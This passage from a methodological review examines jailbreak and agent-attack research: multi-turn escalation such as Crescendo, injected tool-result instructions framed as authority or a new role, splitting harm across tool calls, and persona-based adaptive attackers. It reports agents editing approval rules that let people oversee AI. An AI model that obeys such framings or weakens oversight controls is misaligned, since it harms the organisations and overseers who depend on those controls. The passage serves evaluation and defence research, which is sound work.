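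In its announcement of the study, Cisco argues that security has to move outside the model, to measures such as monitoring and runtime guardrails, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but Cisco also chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and labeled which attacks succeeded. Conley and Chang took those labels as given. The absolute rates describe how the models did against Cisco's prompts and shouldn't be read as estimates of how often attacks succeed in practice.

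### Comparing attacks under equal budgets

In *MT-JailBench*, also from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five published multi-turn attacks on chat models under the same conditions. The attacks were Crescendo and four later automated methods: Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. Each tried to elicit 159 harmful behaviours drawn from HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. The original papers had allowed different numbers of turns, retries and strategies, and used different judges, so a higher reported success rate did not necessarily mean a better attack.

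Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and didn't let any of them restart after failing. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. This is what happened to the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Original budget, usual judge | Limited budget, usual judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
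|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

On GPT-5, Crescendo, the oldest and one of the simplest of the five attacks, rose from last place to second, while Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. Crescendo came first on the other three target models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Foot-in-the-Door's success depended heavily on a lenient judge and hardly at all on a large budget. On GPT-4o, requiring all three judges to agree cut its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6% with the original budget.

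The smaller budget reduced the success rates of ActorBreaker and X-Teaming more, as one would expect, since both normally start again with a new approach when the first one fails. Without restarts, ActorBreaker's rate fell by more than half on all four models.

Requiring three judges to agree removes many false positives, but one overly strict judge can exclude a real success, so the final column isn't necessarily the most accurate. The ranking of the five attacks is more informative than their absolute rates because all five were scored by the same rule.

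To find out why some attacks did better, Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their equivalents from another attack. Replacing the method of writing the attacker's messages made the most difference, lowering the success rate substantially. Replacing the method of revising failed messages had a more moderate effect, as did replacing the rules for deciding whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. They rank the components in this order but don't give a percentage for each. They also tried only one sequence of replacements, so a different starting point might have produced a different order.

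The two attacks with the best message-writing methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the model's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance, though they can revise a message that fails. This suggests that reacting to the conversation helps, but it isn't conclusive because the methods also differ in other ways.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming prepares a separate strategy for each run, with its own persona and plan. Crescendo uses one strategy, but each run produces a different conversation because its attacking model chooses words partly at random. Each method had up to 15 runs, with the same rules for revising messages and retrying. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same rate.

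Against GPT-4o, the opening messages of different X-Teaming runs were less similar in meaning than those of Crescendo runs, with average similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.81. Averaged over all turns, the scores were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.82. So conversations that started from different strategies grew more alike as they went on, perhaps because they were all leading to the same harmful request. Testing a long list of named strategies therefore isn't necessarily more thorough than running one good strategy repeatedly.

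*MT-JailBench* doesn't include single-turn attacks, so it can't show whether a conversation is more dangerous than a series of separate prompts. It does show that differences in budget and judging can change attack success rates by more than the gap other studies report between single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

### Flattening conversations into one prompt

Keeping the attacker's words but removing the turns tests the effect of turns more directly. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using the 537 successful attack conversations that Li and colleagues had published the year before. They combined the attacker's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three formats, and sent the prompts to four chat models. For comparison, they replayed the original conversations to the same models.

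The paper reports that single prompts did better than conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure compares the best of three single prompts, each in a different format, with one conversation, so the single-prompt attacker had three tries. Taken separately, the formats did about as well as the conversations. Across 12 comparisons (three formats on four models), the single prompts had a higher success rate in six and a lower one in six, and on average their rate was less than two points higher. On GPT-4o, for example, the conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the three formats 68.2%, 81.4% and 85.8%. On Llama 3 70B, all three formats did worse than the conversations.

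The results also depend on the threshold for success. Ha and colleagues scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted anything from 0.25 up as a success. If only a score of 1 counts, the single prompts did worse than the conversations in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations scored 1, compared with between 15.6% and 22.9% of the single prompts. Using multiple turns may therefore have mattered more for getting a fully harmful answer than a partly harmful one.

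The comparison has biases in both directions. Single prompts were favoured because the replayed conversations used fixed messages, written by people in response to a different model's replies, which could not adapt to the new replies. They were also favoured because the judge was given only the last reply in each conversation, whereas the reply to a single prompt covered all the attacker's questions. The choice of dataset favoured the conversations, since every one of them had already succeeded once in that form.

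If the results are roughly right, much of the attack's effect came from the text, and the model didn't have to be led through it step by step. Turns may matter more for discovering an attack than for delivering it, because the people who wrote these messages learned what worked by trying things and reading the replies. They might never have written the same text without the conversation. A defence that looks only for suspicious patterns across turns could miss the same attack when it arrives in one message.

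A dataset that keeps only successful attacks will produce high success rates by design, so comparing it with an unselected list of single prompts would reveal little about the effect of using multiple turns. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one such dataset, *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns for testing chat models. They trained models to write attacks, kept the attacks that worked against a group of target models, and used those to train better attackers. The resulting test is demanding, with a success rate on one model 54 points above that of the next-best multi-turn dataset.

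### Why conversation length is misleading

Checking whether longer multi-turn attacks succeed more often doesn't avoid these problems, even with a large sample, because an attack's length can depend on whether it succeeds. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show this in *PSYCHOPASS*. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open-weight chat models, and 69.6% succeeded. Each attack stopped as soon as the judge scored it a success, or after eight turns otherwise. Every failure therefore lasted eight turns, while successes lasted 3.3 turns on average.

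In this data, attacks fail more often in longer conversations, but only because a successful attack ends the conversation. The pattern might suggest that a long conversation makes a model safer. Plotting the share of attacks that have succeeded by each turn would suggest the opposite, because that share can only rise. Neither pattern shows how the conversation history affects the model.

Ozmen and Majumdar tried to predict whether an attack would succeed from the path the conversation took. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured features of the path from message to message, such as its total length and how direct it was. They trained simple classifiers on these features and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than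 chance, and 1 is perfect.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, based almost entirely on the length of the conversation. Removing the number of turns from the data made no real difference, because the total length of the path also grows with every turn. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

They estimate how much of the original performance came from length by assuming that the features follow normal distributions, and that length and shape are independent within each group. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how far apart successes and failures are. The contributions of length and shape add up as squares:

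d² = d_length² + d_shape².

An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d ≈ 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.700 to d_shape ≈ 0.74. The share due to length is therefore 1 − (0.74/3.35)², or about 95%. The exact share depends on the assumptions, but the fall in AUROC does not depend on them.

The corrected analysis still keeps only about 640 of the 5,240 successes, because most came before the sixth turn, while it keeps essentially all of the roughly 2,290 failures. It therefore shows what distinguishes slow successes from failures, which may not apply to attacks that work quickly.

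The same selection affects any attempt to measure risk turn by turn. Suppose a tester calculates the chance of success at each turn among attacks that haven't yet succeeded. The easy goals drop out first, so this chance may fall in later turns even if the conversation history has no effect on the model. In a better experiment, the tester would decide in advance when to make the harmful request, then compare results for the same request at different turns.

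### Framing and position in agent tests

Two studies from 2026 vary these conditions for agents that use tools. *David vs. Goliath* trains one model to persuade another to misuse its tools. The attacker's success rate in training peaked at 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns, although the single-message attacker could write at greater length.

The other is *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Rashidi gave such agents 20 simulated office tasks and hid an attacker's instruction in the result of one tool call. The attack succeeded if the agent then used a tool with the attacker's chosen target, such as an outside email address. Rashidi calls each tool call a turn, but the user sent only one message, so these were single-turn sessions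 with several steps.

The experiments varied one condition at a time: the position of the payload, the limit on the number of steps, the framing of the instruction, and the model. The position made the largest difference for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Tool call containing the payload | Trials in which the agent reached it | Trials in which it obeyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
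| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Most of this decline occurred because the agent never reached the payload, rather than because it resisted the attack. Every task needed at most three tools, and the agent often had its answer after one. In 13 of the 20 trials with the payload in the second tool call, the agent finished before reaching it. A normal run would not reach the fourth or fifth position.

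When the agent reached the payload, it obeyed 67% of the time at the first position, 57% at the second and 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that a few harmless results may establish the task in the agent's context and make a later intrusion easier to ignore. But there were only seven trials at each of the later positions, and the difference between the first and third positions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). The tasks that lasted long enough to reach the third position may also have differed from the others.

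The limit on steps made almost no difference. With the payload in the first tool call, the success rate was 60% with a limit of three or five steps and 65% with a limit of seven, a difference of one trial. At the second and third positions, the rates were identical under all three limits. The agents usually finished within three steps, so they rarely used the extra ones. This is weak evidence about multi-turn attackers, because the limit applied to the agent's work on one request, and raising it didn't give the attacker more tries. The limit might matter for longer tasks, as Rashidi acknowledges.

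When Rashidi repeated the position experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack succeeded. In nine of the 20 trials with the payload in the first tool call, however, the model didn't use any tools and so never received the payload. In the other 11, it received the payload but didn't follow it. Those 11 trials are evidence of resistance, but a success rate of zero doesn't distinguish resistance from avoiding tools, which makes an agent less useful.

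Rashidi's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of framing. It kept the model, tasks, position and requested action the same and changed only the framing of the hidden instruction, with one try per task. GPT-4o mini obeyed a plain instruction in 5 of 20 trials, compared with 11 when the instruction was framed as helping the user, 12 when it was framed as authoritative and urgent, and 15 when it gave the agent a new role. The agent reached the instruction in 18 or 19 trials under every framing, so the differences come from how it responded.

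Rashidi reports that none of the differences is statistically significant, and estimates that confirming the gap between the plain and authority framings would take about 28 trials of each. But the paper compares the other framings only with the authority framing, and the lowest p-value among those comparisons is 0.054. It doesn't test the largest gap, which is between the plain instruction and the new role. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.004 for that pair, still below 0.05 after correcting for the six possible pairs.

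There is some evidence that framing alone, without extra turns or attempts, can make an agent more likely to carry out a harmful instruction. This evidence comes from one older model and 20 tasks. Each framing had only one template, so the particular wording may have mattered as much as the type of framing. The instruction also arrived all at once in a tool result, and a false context that a user builds up over several messages may have a larger or smaller effect.

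## Scripted tests in which the agent works in a lasting workspace

In a scripted test, researchers write most or all of the user's messages in advance and send every agent the same ones in the same order. This lets them study a context that builds up over several messages. The script fixes when the harmful request arrives, so a conversation doesn't end early because the attack worked. Such early endings made conversation length misleading in Ozmen and Majumdar's data. Other researchers can run the same script on a new model.

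The drawback is that a fixed script can't react to the agent. This matters less for office work than for chat, because a request to open a file makes sense whatever the agent has just said. But if the agent refuses the harmful request, the script continues unchanged, whereas a real attacker might try to get around the refusal.

The workspace in these tests keeps the agent's changes from one turn to the next. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a workshop paper, proposes that an agent's actions can move a system into a risky state, which may then make further risky actions more likely. A test that reset the files after every message couldn't detect such an effect.

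### How Boiling the Frog works

*Boiling the Frog*, the source of the release-policy example, came out in May 2026 and contains 157 scripts, or "chains", of up to 20 turns. Of these, 103 have one payload and 32 have more than one. The other 22 are controls, which contain only legitimate requests in similar settings.

Bisconti and colleagues start each chain by choosing a risk and an office setting, such as human resources or security operations. They then write the files, the user's messages and a definition of the file state that counts as unsafe. Thirty chains cover risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. Another 20 use settings that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and 85 cover problems more specific to agents, such as falsifying records or bypassing controls.

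A typical run goes as follows:

1. The harness creates a fresh folder in an isolated container with no network access. The agent has three tools, which list a folder, read a file and write a file.
2. The user asks for some legitimate work, which shows whether the agent can find, understand and edit the files.
3. The user adds pressure, such as a deadline or a supervisor's wishes.
4. The user makes the harmful request, usually around the middle of the chain or later.
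5. The judge compares the file before and after that turn with the definition of the unsafe state.
6. The user continues with further requests, and the file stays as the agent left it.

The system prompt describes the agent as an office assistant and doesn't mention a test. After each turn, the harness adds a short record of the files the agent read and wrote, so the agent can keep track of its work.

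Judging starts with fixed rules, such as checking the value of a field. If the file has changed but the rules can't settle the verdict, a language model (gpt-oss-120b) compares the original file with the changed one. An agent therefore passes if it promises to weaken a policy but never edits the file, and fails if it objects but still makes the edit. Each attack is judged successful, blocked or uncertain, and the attack success rate is the share of all verdicts, including uncertain ones, that are successes.

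### The results and the uncertain cases

The attacks succeeded in 623 of 1,403 scored cases, or 44.4%. The table gives the rate for each of the nine models, the rate if every uncertain case had been a success, and the rate in the loss-of-control scenarios.

| Model | Success rate | With uncertain cases as successes | Loss-of-control scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 98.7% | 100% |
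| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 92.9% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 60.9% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 61.5% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 46.8% | 70% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 30.8% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 42.9% | 80% |

The judge returned an uncertain verdict in 278 cases, a fifth of the total. Bisconti and colleagues count these as failed attacks, so they call their rate conservative. But counting them this way could overstate safety, because in each uncertain case the agent did change the file and the judge couldn't determine whether the change was unsafe. Counting all of them as successes would raise the overall rate to 64.2%.

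It would also change the ranking, giving GPT-5.3 Codex the lowest rate instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Devstral 2512 would stay third, but its rate would rise from 50.6% to 92.9%, close to those of the two models above it, because it clearly blocked only 11 of its 156 attacks. The true rates probably lie between the two columns, but Bisconti and colleagues don't report checking the judge against human reviewers, which would narrow the range. Only four successes separate Claude Haiku 4.5 from GPT-5.3 Codex, so the test can't establish which of them resists these attacks better.

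The overall rate of 44.4% also depends heavily on which models were tested, since each of the nine has about the same weight. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Seed 2.0 Lite, it would be 31.3%. Several of the nine, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small, cheap models, and their results may not hold for their developers' larger models. The overall rate is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks on office agents succeed.

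Each model went through each chain only once, so the results don't show how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The paper also has some discrepancies. Its description of the scoring implies one scored case for each of the 135 chains with a payload, but each model has about 156. Its policy section gives an overall rate of 42.6% and a loss-of-control rate of 94.0%, while the results section gives 44.4% and 93.3%. These problems don't change the broad picture, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

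### Why an average can hide a complete failure

In the loss-of-control scenarios, the agent weakens something that lets people oversee an AI system, such as the approval rule in the release policy. These attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time overall and at least 70% of the time against every model. GPT-5.3 Codex had one of the lower overall attack success rates, at 23.1%, but failed every loss-of-control case.

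The rates in the loss-of-control category are all multiples of ten, so each model probably had ten cases. If so, these cases made up about 6% of GPT-5.3 Codex's total but more than a quarter of its 36 failures, and its rate on everything else would be about 18%. If half of the benchmark had consisted of loss-of-control cases, the same behaviour would have given the model an overall rate of about 59%. The overall rate depends on the mix of scenarios the researchers chose, and an attacker can choose a different mix.

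Ten cases is a small sample. A model with a true failure rate of 74% would fail all ten about one time in 20. But six of the nine models failed every case, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear how far the result applies beyond these scripts.

Attacks succeeded less often in the other Code of Practice categories. In the CBRN scenarios, GPT-5.3 Codex failed half the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 40% of the time. In the cyberattack scenarios, no model failed more than 62% of the time. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers have trained and tested their models more thoroughly on these two risks, and that the loss-of-control requests are harder to recognise as dangerous because they look so much like ordinary edits. They accept that the near-total failure on the loss-of-control requests is therefore partly a limitation of the scenarios.

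It is also unclear whether the user had the authority to request the change. As Bisconti and colleagues describe it, the system prompt covers the agent's role, its tools and where it may work, but not who may change which policy. Unless the workspace files specify this, an agent that weakened the rule may have been following a plausible instruction rather than ignoring a warning.

Either way, an approval rule gives a company little protection if it sits in a file that the agent can edit and will change on request. Bisconti and colleagues recommend keeping such controls where the agent can't write to them and requiring a person to approve changes. They point out that the attacks are not sophisticated and that fairly standard controls should stop many of them.

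### Whether a gradual build-up makes the attack work

The benchmark is named for the idea that people will accept a change in small steps that they would reject all at once. To test whether this applies to agents, Bisconti and colleagues grouped the chains by the turn in which the first payload appeared. Chains with a payload in the first turn had a lower success rate than the main groups with later payloads, and the rate was highest when the first payload appeared between turns 3 and 10. The researchers take this as support for the idea.

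However, Bisconti and colleagues didn't run the same scenarios at both positions. Each chain has its own files, payload and timing, so the later payloads may have been harder to recognise as harmful. A different mix of risks could also produce a gap, even if position had no effect. For example, if loss-of-control attacks succeeded 93% of the time and all others 40%, a late group in which a fifth of the payloads were loss-of-control attacks would have a rate of 51%, while an early group with none would have a rate of 40%. The paper doesn't report the mix of risks in each group, so readers can't rule this out.

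The pattern also differs between models. GPT-5.3 Codex, GLM 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had low failure rates when the risk came early or escalated quickly, and higher rates in other chains. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 72% of the "slow-boil" chains, which fits the frog idea. But it also failed every loss-of-control chain, and if many of the slow-boil chains were also loss-of-control chains, that could account for much of the 72%. Devstral 2512, by contrast, failed every chain in which the risk came early or escalated quickly, and did better when the request changed suddenly.

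A direct test would deliver the same payload, with the same set of files, in the first turn, after several unrelated tasks, or after the gradual build-up. The files would have to be in the same state each time the payload arrived, since earlier edits might otherwise make the harmful change easier. If only the build-up raised the success rate above that of the first-turn version, the framing would be the likely cause. If the unrelated tasks raised it just as much, the length of the conversation would be enough to explain the effect.

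### The same tasks in one turn and in several

MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark first published in February 2026, comes closer to this design. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 365 harmful tasks, each as a single request and as a series of two to seven messages. The agents worked with files, a terminal, a web browser, a database or the note-taking program Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each single request as several messages with the same harmful aim, either hiding the harmful part behind an extra step or dividing the task among the turns.

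GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent completed the task, refused, or failed for another reason, and only completed tasks counted as successes. The longer versions therefore didn't give the attacker extra tries at the same goal, which avoids the main problem with most comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. If anything, the longer versions gave the agent more chances to refuse.

The attack success rate rose for all six models, by an average of 16 percentage points. It rose least for DeepSeek-V3.2, by 8.8 points, but that model already completed about 80% of the single requests. It rose most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 27.1 points, from about 45% to 72%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 51%, which was 14 points above its single-turn rate.

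For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rate fell by 28.1 points, almost exactly as much as the attack success rate rose. So the rewritten attacks worked because the model refused less often, not because the tasks became easier for it to carry out. In 302 runs, about 14% of the total, the agents failed for reasons other than refusal. Of those failures, 74% were technical, so a more capable agent could succeed in some of these cases.

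This is good evidence that an agent may carry out a task spread over several messages that it would refuse in a single message. It doesn't show that spreading the task out is responsible, because the rewriting also changed the wording and concealed the purpose. Separating these effects would require combining the rewritten messages into a single prompt, as Ha and colleagues did with attacks on chat models.

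Li, Yu and colleagues did vary the number of turns in a smaller experiment with 70 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, they divided the attacks into more steps, up to ten turns. In the other, they kept the original steps and inserted simple, unrelated tasks between them. The success rate increased with the number of turns in both versions, though dividing the attack worked better. The unrelated tasks did nothing to make the harmful request look legitimate, so some of the apparent effect of framing may come from the length of the conversation. However, the experiment covered only one model, and the unrelated tasks came between the steps of an attack, not before the whole attack.

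MT-AgentRisk's early turns also differ from those in *Boiling the Frog*, which are legitimate work and would be harmless even if the user stopped there. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses MT-AgentRisk to test a method of detecting attacks, describes every turn in the benchmark as advancing the attack. A rise in attack success on MT-AgentRisk therefore only indirectly supports the idea that an innocent start makes an agent less careful.

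The scores were fairly stable across repeated runs. On 100 of the tasks, three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave average success rates of 43% for single requests and 88% for the longer versions, with standard deviations below 3 points. But the 88% is hard to reconcile with the 72% for the full benchmark. Li, Yu and colleagues say they chose the 100 tasks at random, and the success rate on a random sample of that size should normally be within about 8 points of the full result. The two tests may have differed in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

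In the same study, four security experts each rewrote 25 harmful requests by hand, without having seen the benchmark's methods or examples. Their attacks succeeded 93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 39% for the same tasks as single requests. The experts' advantage over the automated method looks large against the benchmark's 72% but small against the 88%. Neither comparison is exact, because the requests may not have been the same.

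Li, Yu and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than Bisconti and colleagues did. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of a sample of its verdicts, and a separate set of rules matched about 95%. The sample included only runs that the judge had marked as completed, so the check can detect false successes but not successful attacks that the judge missed.

### When each tool call looks harmless

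STAC, from September 2025, focuses on attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking tool calls. For example, deleting a file may be harmless if another copy exists, but not if an earlier step has already removed that copy.

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 such cases in simulated settings that included banking, travel and office work. Each contains two to six tool calls, and only the last is meant to reveal the harm. The researchers used language models to plan the sequences and ran every call to check that it worked. They then wrote the early part of the conversation themselves, including the agent's tool calls, and gave it to each agent as a history. The agent under test therefore decided only what to do at the end, when an attacking model sent up to three messages and could adapt them to the agent's replies.

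On average across eight models, the attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time with the first of these messages, 88.9% by the second and 91.2% by the third. Each model explicitly refused less than 4% of the time. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged the results, so anything it tends to miss could affect several parts of the test.

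Li, He and colleagues compared STAC with a single message that asked for the same final result. On 390 of the cases, the single message succeeded 72.8% of the time and STAC 95.1%. They attribute the gap to spreading the harm across several steps and checking that the steps work. But STAC could also send up to three attacking messages, while the baseline sent one. If all the cases were equally difficult, two independent attempts with the single message, each with a 72.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once 93% of the time.

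The reasons for failure also differed from those in MT-AgentRisk. The agents explicitly refused only 0.5% of the single messages, so nearly all the failures had some other cause. An agent may have misunderstood the request or lacked the information to complete it. The prepared history could have helped by supplying details and putting the files in the right state. In this comparison, the extra turns may therefore have affected the agent's ability to do the task more than its willingness.

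The results for the three attacking messages also suggest how much a fixed script can miss. Stopping after the first message would have given a success rate of 80.0% instead of 91.2%. The difference was much larger when the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call. This cut the success rate of the first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate was back to 86.7% by the third. A test that stopped after one message would have greatly overstated this defence's usefulness against an attacker who kept trying.

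Even then, the attacker could adapt only at the last stage and for at most three messages. In tests with an adaptive simulated user, the attacker can also change the earlier steps or give up on a plan that isn't working. A low attack success rate on a fixed script shows that the agent resisted that script, but an attacker who can see where the script failed may be able to write a better one.

### How the harness changes the score

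An agent can get a low attack success rate by doing very little. To detect this, Bisconti and colleagues combine results from harmful and harmless requests in what they call the Safe Agency Score (SAS):

SAS = BSS × max(BAC − UAC, 0).

BSS is the share of benign tasks that the agent completes correctly. BAC is the share of benign cases in which it changes a file, and UAC is the share of harmful cases in which it makes the unsafe change. To score well, an agent has to make the harmless changes and leave out the harmful ones. An agent that never edits anything scores zero because its BAC is zero, and one that makes every requested edit also scores zero because its BAC and UAC are equal.

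They then ran some of the models in other harnesses. Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose agent programs, while Codex is OpenAI's coding tool and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Model | Harness | Attack success rate | Benign cases with a file change | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Benchmark's own | 23.1% | 91.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Benchmark's own | 20.5% | 65.0% | 45.2% |
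| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 70.9% | 46.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Benchmark's own | 20.6% | 83.6% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenClaw | 23.4% | 85.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Benchmark's own | 92.9% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Hermes | 91.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 92.3% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.3 Codex almost stopped editing files in the Codex harness, which made it look about six times safer by attack success rate alone. In the benchmark's own harness, it changed a file in 91.9% of benign cases and made the unsafe change in 23.1% of harmful ones, a gap of 68.8 points. It completed nearly all the benign tasks correctly, so its SAS was almost the same as the gap. In the Codex harness, the two figures were 6.4% and 2.6%, a gap of 3.8 points. Its SAS of 0.6% there implies that it completed only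 about 16% of the benign tasks correctly.

Bisconti and colleagues don't say why this happened. Codex has a read-only mode, so a permission setting is one possible cause, but that is a guess. The result doesn't show how Codex behaves for ordinary users, who would soon notice if it couldn't edit files.

The other harnesses changed the success rate by less than four points, which could easily be due to chance with about 156 cases and a single run. Most models ran in only one or two of the other harnesses, so the table can't show whether Claude Code, for example, would have a similar effect on another model.

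The agents refused only five times across 1,020 benign control cases, which is some further evidence that low attack success rates didn't come from refusing everything. But some models did become less active after an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 1.3 fewer files and wrote about half a file less per turn after the first payload than before it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote slightly more. The later turns asked for different work, but every model received the same requests, so the contrast between the models is informative.

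The SAS also has a weakness, because an agent can improve its score while becoming easier to attack. In Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate and SAS both rose. Suppose one agent makes 60% of the benign changes and none of the harmful ones, while another makes 95% of the benign changes and 25% of the harmful ones. If both complete all their benign tasks correctly, the first scores 60% and the second 70%. A company might prefer the second agent for routine documents, but probably not for its approval rules. The SAS gives usefulness and harm equal weight, whatever the harm is, so it can't replace the attack success rate.

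Changes to the harness can also make an agent safer without making it much less able to complete benign tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues had agents try out their tools in a sandbox before the test and write down what could go wrong. Putting these notes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's context cut the attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk from 72% to 22%. On 170 separate benign tasks, the model with the notes refused none and completed 94.1%, compared with 95.3% without them. A single attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would hide the 50-point difference that the notes made.

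### One model in eight agent designs

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agent design. The researchers ran one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent designs, including AutoGPT, CrewAI and LangGraph. The designs differ in how they plan, store information, call tools and pass work to other agents. Each agent answered 91 research questions over several turns while the researchers gradually introduced 14 kinds of attack, without resetting the agent's state.

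They counted "security breaks", a broader category than the unsafe edits in *Boiling the Frog*. A break could be an unauthorised or unsafe tool call, an action on behalf of someone without the authority to request it, or a corrupted goal or memory. A wrong answer also counted if the record of the run showed that the attack had caused it, and such answers made up 18% of the breaks. Two people labelled the ambiguous cases separately and agreed well on a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

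The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with wider access to tools, more retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools tended to do worse. All eight designs got the same questions and, where possible, the same tools and limits, so the differences are unlikely to come from the model or the tasks. But the designs differ in several ways at once, and the ranking alone doesn't show which differences matter.

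Puppala and colleagues switched off individual features in two of the agents. Removing lasting memory reduced breaks by up to 35% for attacks that plant misleading text in retrieved documents or interfere with the agent's plan. Removing retries greatly reduced breaks from attacks that run up the user's costs. More permissive settings raised the break rate from 58% to 81% for attacks on costs, and from 18% to 46% for attacks through delegation. These comparisons are more useful than the ranking to someone building an agent, because the builder can change these settings.

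The figures for individual attacks need more caution because some contradict each other. Puppala and colleagues report an average break rate of 54% for "authorisation confusion", in which the agent misjudges who may tell it what to do. Yet they list only one of the eight designs as having a rate of 30% or more for this attack. Even if that design failed every time, the average could not exceed 39%. For direct prompt injection, they list all eight designs at 30% or more but give an average below 20%. They repeated only part of the experiment with a second model, and there the designs ranked in the same order but the break rates changed.

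## Tests with a simulated malicious user who adapts

A language model can play the attacker, writing each message after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. Talokar and colleagues used this method in STING (Sequential Testing of Illicit N-step Goal execution), an automated test they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The test covers misuse by the agent's own user.

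### How STING works

Language models fill four roles:

- The **strategist** takes a harmful goal, invents a persona with an innocent reason for asking, and divides the goal into phases, about three on average.
- The **attacker** writes messages as that persona and tries to get the agent to complete each phase in turn.
- The **refusal detector** decides whether the agent refused, and gives a reason.
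- The **phase-completion checker** decides whether a reply that wasn't a refusal did what the phase required.

If the agent refuses or does only part of the work, the attacker reads the judge's reason and tries again. An attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase. If ten turns pass without success, STING starts again with a new persona and plan, up to ten strategies per prompt.

The goals come from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of agent misuse. Talokar and colleagues used 44 of its harmful behaviours, each in four wordings that differ in level of detail and in whether they name the tools to use, for a total of 176 prompts. For comparison, they also sent each prompt to the agent as a single message.

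The tests use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one strategy completed every phase. The AgentHarm score gives partial credit based on checks such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and with suitable arguments. For STING, the AgentHarm score is the best that any strategy achieved.

| Target model | Score, single prompt | Score, STING | Success rate, STING |
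|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 44% |
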